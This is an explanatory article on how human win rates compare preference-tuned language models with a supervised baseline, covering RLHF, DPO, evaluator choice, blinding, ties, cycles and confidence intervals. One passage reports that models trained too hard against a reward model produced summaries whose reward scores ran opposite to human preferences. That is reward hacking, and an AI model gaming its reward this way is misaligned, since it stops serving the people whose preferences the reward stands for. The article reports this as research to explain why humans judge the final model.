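# Human win rates against a supervised baseline: comparing preference-tuned models, and what one expert evaluator can show

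## What is compared, and why people are asked to judge it

A human win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer one language model's answer to another's. Developers often use it to find out whether preference tuning, a late stage of training, has improved a model. They give the same prompts to the tuned model and to the model from before that stage, called the supervised baseline. They then show people both answers and count how often the tuned model's answer wins, though studies differ in how they treat ties. How to interpret the win rate depends on the prompts, the baseline and, more than many readers of these studies notice, the people judging.

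### From raw text to a preference-tuned model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The pretrained model writes fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a hand-picked example. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model at the time, produced three more writing assignments instead of the story.

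Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, describe SFT as "simply training the model to mimic reference responses". The resulting model is the supervised baseline.

Preference tuning then uses a different kind of data, judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then adjust the language model by trial and error until its answers score highly with the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method of the same name (DPO) that uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the language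 model directly on the pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

### One prompt, two answers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a Reddit post with summaries by both kinds of model. In the post, a young man has his first ever date the next day, with a girl he met at a festival. They will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and wants tips. In the supervised model's summary, he is going on a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. The preference-tuned model's summary mentions that this is his first date, that they are cycling, and that he feels nervous and excited and would like tips.

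An evaluator reads the post and both summaries and picks one. Either choice is reasonable, since someone who cares about coverage will probably pick the tuned model's summary, while someone who wants brevity might pick the other, which also keeps the detail that the two people have only just met.

Each such judgment leaves behind a prompt, two answers and a label for the winner. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, start from exactly this kind of record and define the win rate as an average over it:

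$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{tuned}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \text{baseline}}\big[\,p(y \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the tuned model's answer and $y_0$ the baseline's. They prove that, up to an increasing rescaling of the probability inside the brackets, this quantity is the only measure of a model that rises when people become more likely to prefer the model's answer and that weights every prompt and answer by how often each occurs.

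The designer of a study chooses the prompts and both models, but cannot choose the probability $p$ in the formula, which depends on the setting in which the judgments are collected, including who gives them. A different group of evaluators may therefore have a different true win rate, and using more prompts does not reduce that difference.

### Why the supervised model is the opponent

Preference tuning normally begins with a copy of the supervised model, and the mathematics keeps referring back to it. The usual RLHF objective, as Rafailov and colleagues set it out, is

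$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $r$ the reward model's score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the supervised model. The second term penalizes the new model for drifting away from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DPO has the same reference built in. Its implicit reward for an answer is $\beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, a measure of how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the supervised model.

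So the two models share their pretraining and their example answers but differ in the preference stage. If people prefer the tuned model, the improvement can be attributed to that stage. A win over the raw pretrained model would be harder to interpret, since it would combine the effects of the preferences and the example answers. For the same reason, both models must have the same size and sampling settings. In any DPO study, it is worth checking which model served as the reference. When the original supervised model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so a win is then measured against a somewhat different baseline.

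An improvement from the preference stage also does not necessarily show that learning from preferences is better, because the stage usually adds a lot of human work. Stiennon and colleagues concede that their comparisons took thousands of labeler hours, and that a fair test would have spent similar effort on more example summaries for the supervised model, which they judged too expensive. Savage and colleagues came closer to a like-for-like test on medical tasks. They started DPO from their best supervised model and reused the same preferred answers, so only the rejected answers were new. For medical exam questions, these were just wrong options drawn at random from the answer list. Accuracy on those questions rose from 28% to 36% for one model and from 33% to 40% for another. DPO brought no improvement in spotting urinary tract infections in case descriptions, a simple classification task.

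### Why people do the judging

Those exam questions have an answer key, so there is no need to ask people which response they prefer. Two physicians marked each answer right or wrong and agreed 97.2% of the time.

Most of what people want from a chatbot has no single correct answer. Labelers classified about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers as open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering. No single text is the correct response to one of their illustrative prompts, which is a request for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal.

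Researchers had long scored answers against a reference text anyway. ROUGE, the standard metric for summaries, rewards overlap in wording with a summary that a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched their labelers' choices about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from supervised models and about 50%, no better than chance, on pairs from a preference-tuned model. The tuned models also had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models, even though people preferred the tuned ones.

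The reference texts can be poor too. On a set of news articles, the labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to the official summary. The researchers suspected an error and checked the 20 cases out of 143 in which the official summary was rated furthest below those sentences. The summary left out a key point in 13 of them and contained information that was not in the article in 10.

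A reward model is built to predict human choices, so it seems a better substitute for human judges, but its scores can become unreliable when RLHF trains the language model to raise them. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately trained summarization models too hard against an early reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. Having people judge the final model guards against that failure. Some studies now replace the human evaluator with a language model, called an LLM judge, which raises other problems.

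### How the practice arose

Before the 2020 summarization study, Ziegler and colleagues had also tuned a language model on human preferences, but their labelers rated its summaries highly while the researchers thought them fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, responded in the 2020 study by working much more closely with their labelers. They recruited labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, gave them paid training, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. There were probably a few dozen labelers, since 21 answered a voluntary survey and the acknowledgements thank 36 contractors by name.

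Their headline figures are win rates against the summary that the Reddit poster had written, not head-to-head win rates between the tuned model and its supervised counterpart. People preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times that size. For a tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters, the win rate was about 65% even after a correction for its longer summaries.

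We can use the two win rates, 61% and 43%, to estimate how often the small tuned model would beat the large supervised one in a direct comparison. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption, gives each contestant one strength and takes the odds of winning to be the ratio of strengths. Under that assumption, the tuned model would win about 67% of the time. The 18-point difference between the two rates is not itself a win rate. The 67% is an inference rather than a count of verdicts, and Zhang and Ranganath point out that real preferences need not obey the Bradley–Terry assumption.

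On these evaluations, the labelers agreed with one another 73±2% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice between two summaries. That is not high, but the researchers agreed with one another at about the same rate, 73±4%, on a separate set of comparisons. Agreement among labelers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

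Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to general instructions and compared models' outputs directly with those of a supervised model. Their tuned models, InstructGPT, were versions of GPT-3. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, wrote the example answers, ranked outputs for the reward model and did the main evaluations. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts had not been used in training. Ouyang and colleagues plotted every model's win rate against the supervised version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters because its performance was "near the middle of the pack". Win rates against a model that all the others beat, or that none of them beat, would do little to distinguish the others.

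InstructGPT beat this supervised baseline 73.4±2% of the time. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 85±3% of the time, and GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt 71±4% of the time. The win rate against the supervised baseline is the relevant one for preference tuning, because the 85% also includes any improvement from training on example answers.

The evaluators were the same people whose preferences had shaped the model, so a tuned model might win because it had learned their particular tastes. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of labelers from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test and had produced no training data. These held-out labelers ranked the models in much the same way, and they agreed with one another slightly more often than the training labelers did (77.3±1.3% of the time against 72.6±1.5%). This is decent evidence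 against narrow overfitting, but weaker evidence about what the wider public or specialists would prefer, since both groups were contractors from the same labor market, and neither had written the customers' prompts or could know for certain what the customers wanted.

The margins in the two papers are not directly comparable. Stiennon and colleagues report one standard error, while Ouyang and colleagues describe their error bars as 95% confidence intervals, so ±2 in the earlier paper represents about as much uncertainty as ±4 in the later one. The win rate of 73.4% and the agreement of 72.6% happen to be close, but they measure different things. The win rate is how often the tuned model won, and agreement is how often two people picked the same winner, so a model can win half of all comparisons even when its evaluators agree on every one.

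### Who judges which pairs

The InstructGPT project used forty contract labelers, but to save money, it sent most pairs of answers to just one labeler each. The summarization study worked similarly, except that 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which made it possible to calculate agreement between labelers.

Suppose a study has paid for 300 judgments, and one expert judges 300 pairs. The win rate then estimates how often that expert, by their own standard, prefers the tuned model. The data don't show whether a colleague would have preferred it 70% or 45% of the time.

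Thirty people might instead judge ten pairs each, with no overlap. Individual quirks partly cancel out in the average, so the result is a better guide to the group. But if one evaluator favors the tuned model in nine of ten pairs and another in four, the difference may come from their tastes or from the pairs they happened to get, and ten verdicts each are too few to tell which.

Or three people might all judge the same 100 pairs. The study then covers fewer prompts, but researchers can see how the evaluators differ on the same answers. Only this arrangement lets them calculate inter-rater agreement, the rate at which different evaluators reach the same verdict on the same pair.

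Stiennon and colleagues give an example of a pair that divided labelers. A bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14 writes that she dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, and that her bridal party is hard to organize. One summary covers both worries but describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never quite says. The other is accurate but leaves out most of her situation. Of seven labelers, four chose the fuller summary and three the accurate one. The researchers picked this example from ten on which labelers had disagreed, so it is not typical. But if only one of the seven had judged the pair, the dataset would contain a win for one summary or the other, with no sign that the choice was close.

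## Setting up the comparison and collecting the judgments

A labeler picked at random from the seven who judged the bride-to-be's post would choose the fuller summary with probability 4/7, or about 57%. A win rate averages probabilities like this over many prompts, the answers each model might have given, and the people who might have judged them.

### The quantity to estimate

With the evaluators written in, the earlier formula becomes

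$$W=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{tuned}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\text{baseline}}\;\mathbb{E}_{e}\big[\Pr(e\text{ prefers }y\text{ to }y_0\mid x)\big]$$

where $e$ is an evaluator. Even for one person and one pair of answers, the probability in the brackets need not be 0 or 1, since people sometimes change their minds when they see the same pair again.

Each average places a requirement on the design. The prompts $x$ have to come from the population the claim is about. If a hospital wants to know how a model handles its patients' questions, exam questions give an average over the wrong population. The answers $y$ and $y_0$ have to come from the models as people will use them, so nobody may discard a bad answer and generate another. The evaluators $e$ have to be a sample from a specified group, and a study with only one evaluator can't average over evaluators.

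One verdict on one pair of answers per prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate of $W$. If the number of verdicts is fixed, using them on new prompts usually improves the estimate more than using them on extra answers to the same prompts.

### The argument for using win rate at all

Zhang and Ranganath set two conditions that rule out other ways of scoring the models, such as counting the prompts on which the tuned model usually wins. The first, preference-consistency, requires that when there is one prompt and each model has only one possible answer, the score rises with the probability that people prefer the tuned model's answer. The second, prevalence-consistency, requires the score to be an average over prompts and both models' answers, weighted by how often each occurs. For example, if the tuned model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7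 times the score of a model that always gives the first answer plus 0.3 times the score of a model that always gives the second.

Their uniqueness result follows from the two conditions. Any model is a mixture of models that always give one fixed answer, and any set of prompts is a mixture of single prompts, so the second condition makes the score a weighted sum over cases with one prompt and two answers. By the first condition, the score in each case is some increasing function $h$ of the preference probability $p$. The total must therefore be the average of $h(p)$, and the ordinary win rate is the version with $h(p)=p$.

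Counting the prompts on which the tuned model usually wins fails the second condition, because a model that wins 60% of the time on a prompt gets the same credit as one that always wins. Zhang and Ranganath also reject a common measure of training progress, how accurately a model ranks stored pairs of answers, because the model might almost never write those answers itself.

The conditions are reasonable, but a reader can reject them. Someone who cares mainly about the worst answers will reject the second, because under it a dangerous answer that appears once in a thousand prompts barely changes the score. The argument also assumes that preferences are the only data, so it doesn't apply to checking answers against an answer key.

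It also does not settle the choice of $h$, which can change the ranking of two models. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of beating the baseline on every pair, while another has a 95% chance on half the pairs and a 20% chance on the rest. The first has the higher win rate, 60% against 57.5%. If $h$ is the log-odds, which average reward measures under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the second model scores higher, 0.78 against 0.41. A study with one verdict per pair can estimate only the ordinary win rate, because a nonlinear $h$ requires knowing how divided opinion was on each pair.

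### A baseline that had the same chances

A fair baseline has had the same data and the same amount of tuning as its opponent. Giving it the same data matters because plain supervised training on preferred answers already raises the win rate, without any use of the rejected ones. Zhang and Ranganath calculate by how much. If people compare pairs of answers from one model, and that model then trains on the winners until it reproduces their distribution exactly, its win rate against its former self is

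$$0.5+2\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y}\big[\text{average probability that }y\text{ beats another of the model's answers}\big]$$

Suppose a model writes good and bad answers equally often, a good answer always beats a bad one, and equal answers split evenly. A good answer then wins 75% of its comparisons on average and a bad one 25%. The variance of these win rates is 0.0625, which gives a model trained only on the preferred answers a 62.5% win rate against the original. If a preference-tuned model beat the original supervised model by that much, training on the preferred answers alone could account for all of it. Evaluators can check for this by training a second baseline on the preferred answers and comparing the preference-tuned model against that one too.

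Tuning effort is harder to equalize. Zhang and Ranganath ran RLHF on a small open model with four values of the drift penalty $\beta$. On one dataset, the win rates against the same starting model were 70.5%, 63.9%, 69.4% and 54.6% as the penalty increased. A team that tried all four and reported the best would claim a win rate about 16 points higher than a team that tried only the strongest penalty. A trained judge model gave these verdicts, so human figures might differ, but the lesson about effort still applies. If the tuned model is the best of twenty training runs, the baseline should not come from a single run. The team should select both models on a separate set of development prompts, because choosing the best run on the test prompts inflates its score there.

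### Choosing prompts

The training data of both models must not contain the test prompts or close paraphrases of them. Holding out whole sources, such as all the prompts from certain customers, is therefore safer than holding out prompts at random.

A random split also carries over any peculiarities of the training prompts. In *AI University*, Faghih Shojaei, Gulati and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model for a graduate engineering course, using question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written from the textbook, lectures and assignments. They set aside 10% of those pairs for automatic tests, but for the human comparison with the original model they used 100 questions that students had asked the instructor in an earlier semester. The study tests supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning, but the procedure is the same. Real student questions are much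 closer to what the model will face than held-out questions written by ChatGPT.

Designers can use prompts that represent ordinary use to estimate how often users will notice an improvement, but both models may handle most of these prompts equally well. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends varied, open-ended prompts when the goal is realism, and a curated set when the goal is to rank models on a limited budget. Lee compares Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, with MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions. Results varied less from prompt to prompt in MT-Bench, by a factor of 1.5. Lee also claims that curated sets produce wider margins between models, but the median margin was slightly larger in Chatbot Arena (32 points from an even split) than in MT-Bench (29 points). Lee attributes the large Arena margins to selection,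 since pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. The advice seems sound, but the evidence for wider margins is weaker than the evidence for lower variance.

Some designers pick prompts to expose failures, such as questions with a false premise or requests where a wrong dose could do harm. This is a good use of an expert's time, but the way designers find these prompts can bias the result. If they collect prompts on which the baseline did badly, the tuned model will win more often than it would on similar prompts chosen without looking at the baseline's answers. Choosing prompts by topic, or by the failures of a third model, is better. The win rate on these prompts should also be reported separately, because averaging it with the win rate on ordinary prompts gives a number that doesn't describe any population of users.

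### Generating the answers

A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the likely tokens. Near zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable token, so its answer barely changes from one run to the next. At higher temperatures, its answers vary more and sometimes contain mistakes that the most probable answer would not. A win rate therefore holds for a particular temperature, and the sensible choice is the one users will get. If the two models work best at different temperatures, the designer can either use the same setting for both or find the best setting for each on the development prompts. Either choice is defensible if the designer reports it.

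Every generation run has a maximum number of tokens, and a model that reaches it stops mid-sentence. This can bias the comparison without anyone noticing. If the tuned model writes longer answers than the baseline, a tight limit will cut off more of them, and evaluators will mark the model down for a fault the experiment created. The limit should be high enough that hardly any answers reach it, and researchers should record how many do. A prompt that asks for at most 100 words is different, because keeping to that length is part of the task.

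Both models also need the same system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. If one model gets several attempts and a filter picks the best, the other must get the same number of attempts and the same filter.

### Hiding the source and shuffling the order

In a blind comparison, the evaluator sees two answers under neutral labels and isn't told which model wrote which. Chatbot Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. Faghih Shojaei and colleagues withheld the names until all the evaluations were complete, which was sensible because their four expert evaluators also co-wrote the paper.

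Removing the models' names does not blind the evaluator if the answers reveal which model wrote them. When the same researchers compared their course assistant with GPT-5, the evaluators could tell which system had written every answer, because GPT-5 used mathematics beyond the level of the course and the assistant cited the course lectures. The researchers acknowledge that this probably biased the verdicts. A tuned model and its supervised baseline are much more alike, but preference tuning can leave habits, such as frequent headings or a standard closing offer of help, that an evaluator will learn to recognize within an hour.

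One way to check the blinding is to ask evaluators at the end of the session to guess which model wrote each answer in a sample of pairs. If they are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked. A higher rate is ambiguous, because an evaluator who assumes that the better answer came from the newer model will often guess correctly without recognizing either model. Asking for the reason behind each guess helps distinguish recognition from this assumption.

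The order of the two answers should be randomized separately for each pair. If the tuned model's answer is always on the same side, even for just one evaluator, a habit of favoring one side can raise or lower its win rate. Suppose an evaluator automatically picks the left-hand answer in 20% of pairs and prefers the tuned model in 70% of the others. The tuned model's win rate is 76% if its answers are always on the left, 56% if they are always on the right, and 66% if the order is random. Randomizing keeps the habit from favoring either model, but the win rate is still below 70% because the automatic choices split evenly between the models and pull the result toward 50%.

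Judging every pair in both orders would directly show whether the evaluator tends to favor a response because of its position. *LRHP* (2024), a study of how to represent human preferences inside a model, does this with GPT-4 as the judge and relies on the verdicts that agree. With human evaluators, showing each pair twice doubles the work, and they may remember the first showing. The usual compromise is to randomize the order of each pair and record it with the verdict.

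### What to ask, and what answers to allow

Evaluators who are asked only which answer is better must decide for themselves what counts. A rubric, a written list of criteria, narrows this down and can change the result a great deal. Faghih Shojaei and colleagues gave an LLM judge the same 465 pairs of answers under two sets of instructions. In the cases where it named a winner, the judge chose the fine-tuned model 84% of the time when told to compare wording, structure and examples with a reference answer, and 62% of the time when told to compare accuracy and completeness instead. A language model may follow instructions more literally than a person would, but a rubric can also skew the results of a human study if it happens to reward what the training taught.

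The question also affects how often evaluators see any difference. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test set for judge models, includes human verdicts on several criteria. For English answers, the annotators declared a tie in 14% of pairs when judging overall quality, 52% when judging relevance and 96% when judging safety. Ties on overall quality also varied by language, from 2% in Hindi to 34% in Urdu, perhaps because the answers differed or because the annotators had different ideas of what deserves a tie. A study that asks about several criteria should choose its main question in advance, so that researchers can't pick whichever criterion gives the best number.

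If the evaluator must name a winner every time, the results are simple to calculate, but the data don't distinguish a reluctant guess from a firm conviction. A third option allows a tie, and Chatbot Arena adds a fourth for when both answers are bad. Faghih Shojaei and colleagues used the same four options. Their evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model on 47% of the questions and the original on 25%, found the two equally good on 16%, and rejected both on 12%. With only three options, the last two groups would have been combined as 28% ties, hiding the fact that both answers were bad in almost half of those cases.

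The fourth option is useful to an expert evaluator. Without it, a doctor who sees two dangerous answers has to either call them equal or pick the less dangerous one, which then counts as an ordinary win.

### Scoring the ties

Suppose an evaluator judges 100 pairs and gives the tuned model 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties. Studies calculate a win rate from such counts in three ways.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Win rate |
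|---|---|---|
| Divide by all judgments | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Divide by decisive judgments only | 40 / 70 | 57% |
| Count each tie as half a win | (40 + 15) / 100 | 55% |

The 40% win rate is a lead, because the baseline's rate by the same method is only 30%. When ties stay in the denominator but earn no credit, 50% no longer marks equality, so the win rate is meaningful only when compared with the loss rate. The other two methods keep 50% as the point of equality and always agree on which model is ahead, but they differ on the size of the lead. Half credit multiplies the margin above 50% by the share of decisive judgments. Here that share is 70%, so the margin falls from 7.1 points to 5.

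A forced choice would have turned the 30 ties into wins or losses, so the win rate could have been anywhere from 40% to 70%. It would match the half-credit figure if the evaluator split the ties evenly, and the figure that excludes ties if they split in the same ratio as the other judgments. Lee drops ties and describes this as a best case for detecting a difference. In that analysis, other ways of counting ties gave smaller margins and required more judgments.

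A tie can mean that two models are equally good or that the prompt was too easy to separate them. Lee finds that ties are concentrated among closely matched models, which supports the first explanation, while *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) supports the second. In its three datasets, 30 to 40% of the votes were draws, and draws were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy prompts and on prompts with an objectively right answer. Rating systems also predicted votes slightly better when they ignored draws. Both findings can be true, because two models will tie on the capital of France even if one is much better at other tasks. A prompt set full of easy questions will therefore produce many ties and, if a tie counts as half a win, a win rate close to 50%.

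It is safest to publish all the counts, so that readers can calculate whichever version of the win rate they want. Without them, a result can be ambiguous, as in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). A panel of experts compared this ByteDance model with a competitor, DeepSeek R1, and scored every conversation as a win or a loss. The report describes the result as an 8% lead in win rate, as a "win ratio of 8.0%" and as an 8.0% rise in positive feedback from users. A true win ratio of 8% would mean losing 92% of the conversations, which is clearly not the intended meaning. The figure is probably wins minus losses, which would make the split 54% to 46%, but the report gives no formula.

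### What a clean win rate leaves out

Even with fair baselines, good prompts and honest counts, a win rate does not measure the size of the improvement. If two answers are identical except for one misspelling, nearly everyone will prefer the one without it, so a model that only fixed its spelling could win 95% of comparisons. Another model might win 60 comparisons out of 100 through slightly better phrasing and lose the other 40 by inventing facts. To measure the size of these differences, a designer can ask evaluators how much better the winner was, or have them grade each answer separately, as ByteDance's experts did on a scale from 0 to 4.

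A win rate also doesn't measure whether either answer was good. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, all on pairs of models that did not change over the period. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, so the win rate alone would not have shown that voters were rejecting both models more often.

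Chen and colleagues attribute this to rising standards. They found that individual voters, tracked by network address, became harsher over time, even after controlling for the language and difficulty of the prompts. The data contained no prompt text, so the prompts may have become harder in ways those controls missed. They also estimate that the platform's average model in August 2024 would have won about 78% of comparisons with its average model in May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes was about 20% in both months. Users may therefore be no more satisfied than before, even when newer models have a large win rate over an old baseline. A study that collects verdicts over several months should record their dates, because a "both fail" in the last month may reflect a stricter standard than one in the first.

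### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A win rate against one baseline also doesn't show how the model would do against any other opponent. Even if a tuned model beats the baseline and the baseline beats some older model, the tuned model may not beat the older one. Leaderboards depend on the assumption that it would, which is known as transitivity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena's scoring method ranks two models that have never been compared directly by their results against others.

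The assumption can fail even when each individual judgment is perfectly sensible. Imagine three models, A, B and C, and a test set with equal numbers of factual questions, letters to draft and texts to summarize. One evaluator ranks the answers as follows:

| Task | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | A | B | C |
| Letters | B | C | A |
| Summaries | C | A | B |

A beats B on factual questions and summaries, so its win rate over B is 67%. B beats C on factual questions and letters, also 67%. But C beats A on letters and summaries, again 67%. From the first two results, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that A beats C 80% of the time, but A wins only 33%. Three evaluators who each held one of these three rankings would produce the same cycle on a single prompt. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) suggests that real cycles arise in a similar way, when people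 broadly agree about truth and safety but different answers excel at different things, such as brevity or style.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines seven sets of human votes and reports cycles in four of them, though each set had one model that beat every other. In votes on eight image generators, model B beat D 52% of the time, D beat C 52% of the time, and C beat B 51% of the time. Chance could easily produce this cycle, since it takes about 10,000 votes to distinguish 51% from 50% with any confidence. An older set of Chatbot Arena votes also contained a cycle, among weak models, but the analysis included any group of models in which each pair had been compared at least once, so some of those results may rest on very few votes. A newer set of votes on five text models had no cycle.

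Language models used as judges sometimes contradict themselves. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences on long answers, reports that judges' verdicts on three answers to the same question formed a cycle 4.7% of the time for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These cycles are among single answers, and averaging over many prompts may remove them, so they do not show that the models' win rates are also cyclic.

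On this evidence, cycles among closely matched models are possible, but a strong cycle like the 67% example would be surprising. The practical risk arises when a developer chooses between two tuned versions. If one beats the supervised baseline 62% of the time and the other 59%, the second may still win when people compare the two directly. The direct comparison is worth paying for because those figures are close and the two versions may be good at different things.

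## Calculating the win rate and its uncertainty

A difference between win rates of 62% and 59% may be due to chance if each rate is based on few judgments. Suppose evaluators compare one pair of answers for each of 100 prompts, excluding ties, and prefer the tuned model on 60 and the supervised baseline on 40. The estimated win rate is 60%, but another 100 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count. A confidence interval shows how far off the 60% might be because of this variation.

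### An interval for 60 wins in 100

The textbook interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed win rate and $n$ the number of judgments. Here it gives 50.4% to 69.6%. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve, and it works badly when $n$ is small or the result is lopsided. For 20 wins in 20, it runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 judgments can't rule out a lower win rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred datapoints, such as a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions.

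The Wilson interval is a better default. To construct it, take each possible true win rate $p$ in turn and keep those for which the observed rate is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, calculating the standard error from $p$ rather than from the data:

$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Squaring both sides and solving for $p$ gives the two limits:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

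For 60 wins in 100, the center is 59.6% and the half-width is 9.4 points, so the interval runs from 50.2% to 69.1%. The center is slightly below 60% because the formula in effect adds about two wins and two losses to the data. For 20 wins in 20, the interval is a more believable 84% to 100%.

The 95% means that if many teams repeated the study with fresh prompts, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true win rate. In this example, the data are consistent with a tuned model that is barely ahead and with one that wins more than two comparisons in three, so the team can't claim to have shown that the model wins three in five.

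### Testing the result against 50%

A binomial test starts from the assumption that the two models are equally likely to win each comparison, and calculates how often a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would then occur:

$$2\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{100}\approx 0.057$$

The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided, since an equally large lead for the baseline would have been just as surprising. The result is not quite significant at the usual 5% level, even though the Wilson interval just excludes 50%.

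The disagreement arises because wins come in whole numbers. Between equal models, a split of 60 to 40 or worse occurs 5.7% of the time and a split of 61 to 39 or worse 3.5% of the time, so no cutoff gives exactly 5%. The exact test keeps the false positive rate below 5%, so it requires 61 wins. The Wilson interval corresponds to an approximate test that treats the count as continuous, which gives 60 wins a p-value of 0.046. Either method is defensible if the team chose it before seeing the data. A result that is significant under only one method is weak evidence, and reporting both the interval and the p-value lets readers see this.

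The p-value of 0.057 is not the probability that the models are equally good, and a larger p-value would not show that they are. To claim that preference tuning made no difference, a team needs a narrow interval around 50%, and an interval that reaches 69% is much too wide.

Both calculations also assume that the team fixed the number of judgments in advance. If it checks the results after every 20 judgments and stops as soon as they are significant, the chance of a false positive over five checks can rise from 5% to about 14%.

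### How many judgments a study needs

The power of a study is its probability of detecting a real difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) brought power to the attention of language researchers, who had mostly ignored it. In its opening example, 65% of people truly prefer one of two systems. A study of 100 people has a better than 80% chance of finding a significant difference, while a study of 25 has about a 30% chance.

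For a test against 50%, the required number of decisive judgments is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{0.5\,z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the true win rate, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. With a true win rate of 60% and 80% power, the numerator is $0.98+0.41=1.39$ and the denominator 0.1, so $n$ is about 194.

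| True win rate | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | about 780 | about 1,050 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 6,560 |

Halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. The exact binomial test needs a few more judgments than the table gives, and ties increase the number of prompts needed. In the engineering-course study by Faghih Shojaei and colleagues, 28% of verdicts had no winner. At that rate, 194 decisive judgments would take about 270 prompts.

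The value of $p$ in the formula should be the smallest improvement that would matter to the team. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power afterwards from the observed result, because this adds no information about whether the study was large enough. If the true win rate in the 100-judgment study were exactly 60%, the exact test would reach significance only about 46% of the time.

Small studies can also produce inflated estimates. Suppose the true win rate is 55%. A study with 100 decisive judgments has about a 13% chance of finding the tuned model significantly ahead, which requires at least 61 wins. Any such result is a lead of at least 11 points over an even split, more than twice the true lead of 5. If only significant results are published, the published improvements will be inflated.

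Card and colleagues collected 117 human evaluation comparisons from 41 papers presented at a 2019 language-processing conference. In 69% of the comparisons, people rated 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. The most common design had three ratings per item. In simulations based on several large datasets, three people rating 100 items each could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale when items and raters varied as much as they did in most of those datasets. These power figures don't transfer directly to win rates, because the comparisons used rating scales rather than choices between two answers. But a sample of 100 is also limiting for win rates, since 100 decisive judgments give 80% power only when the true win rate is about 64% or higher.

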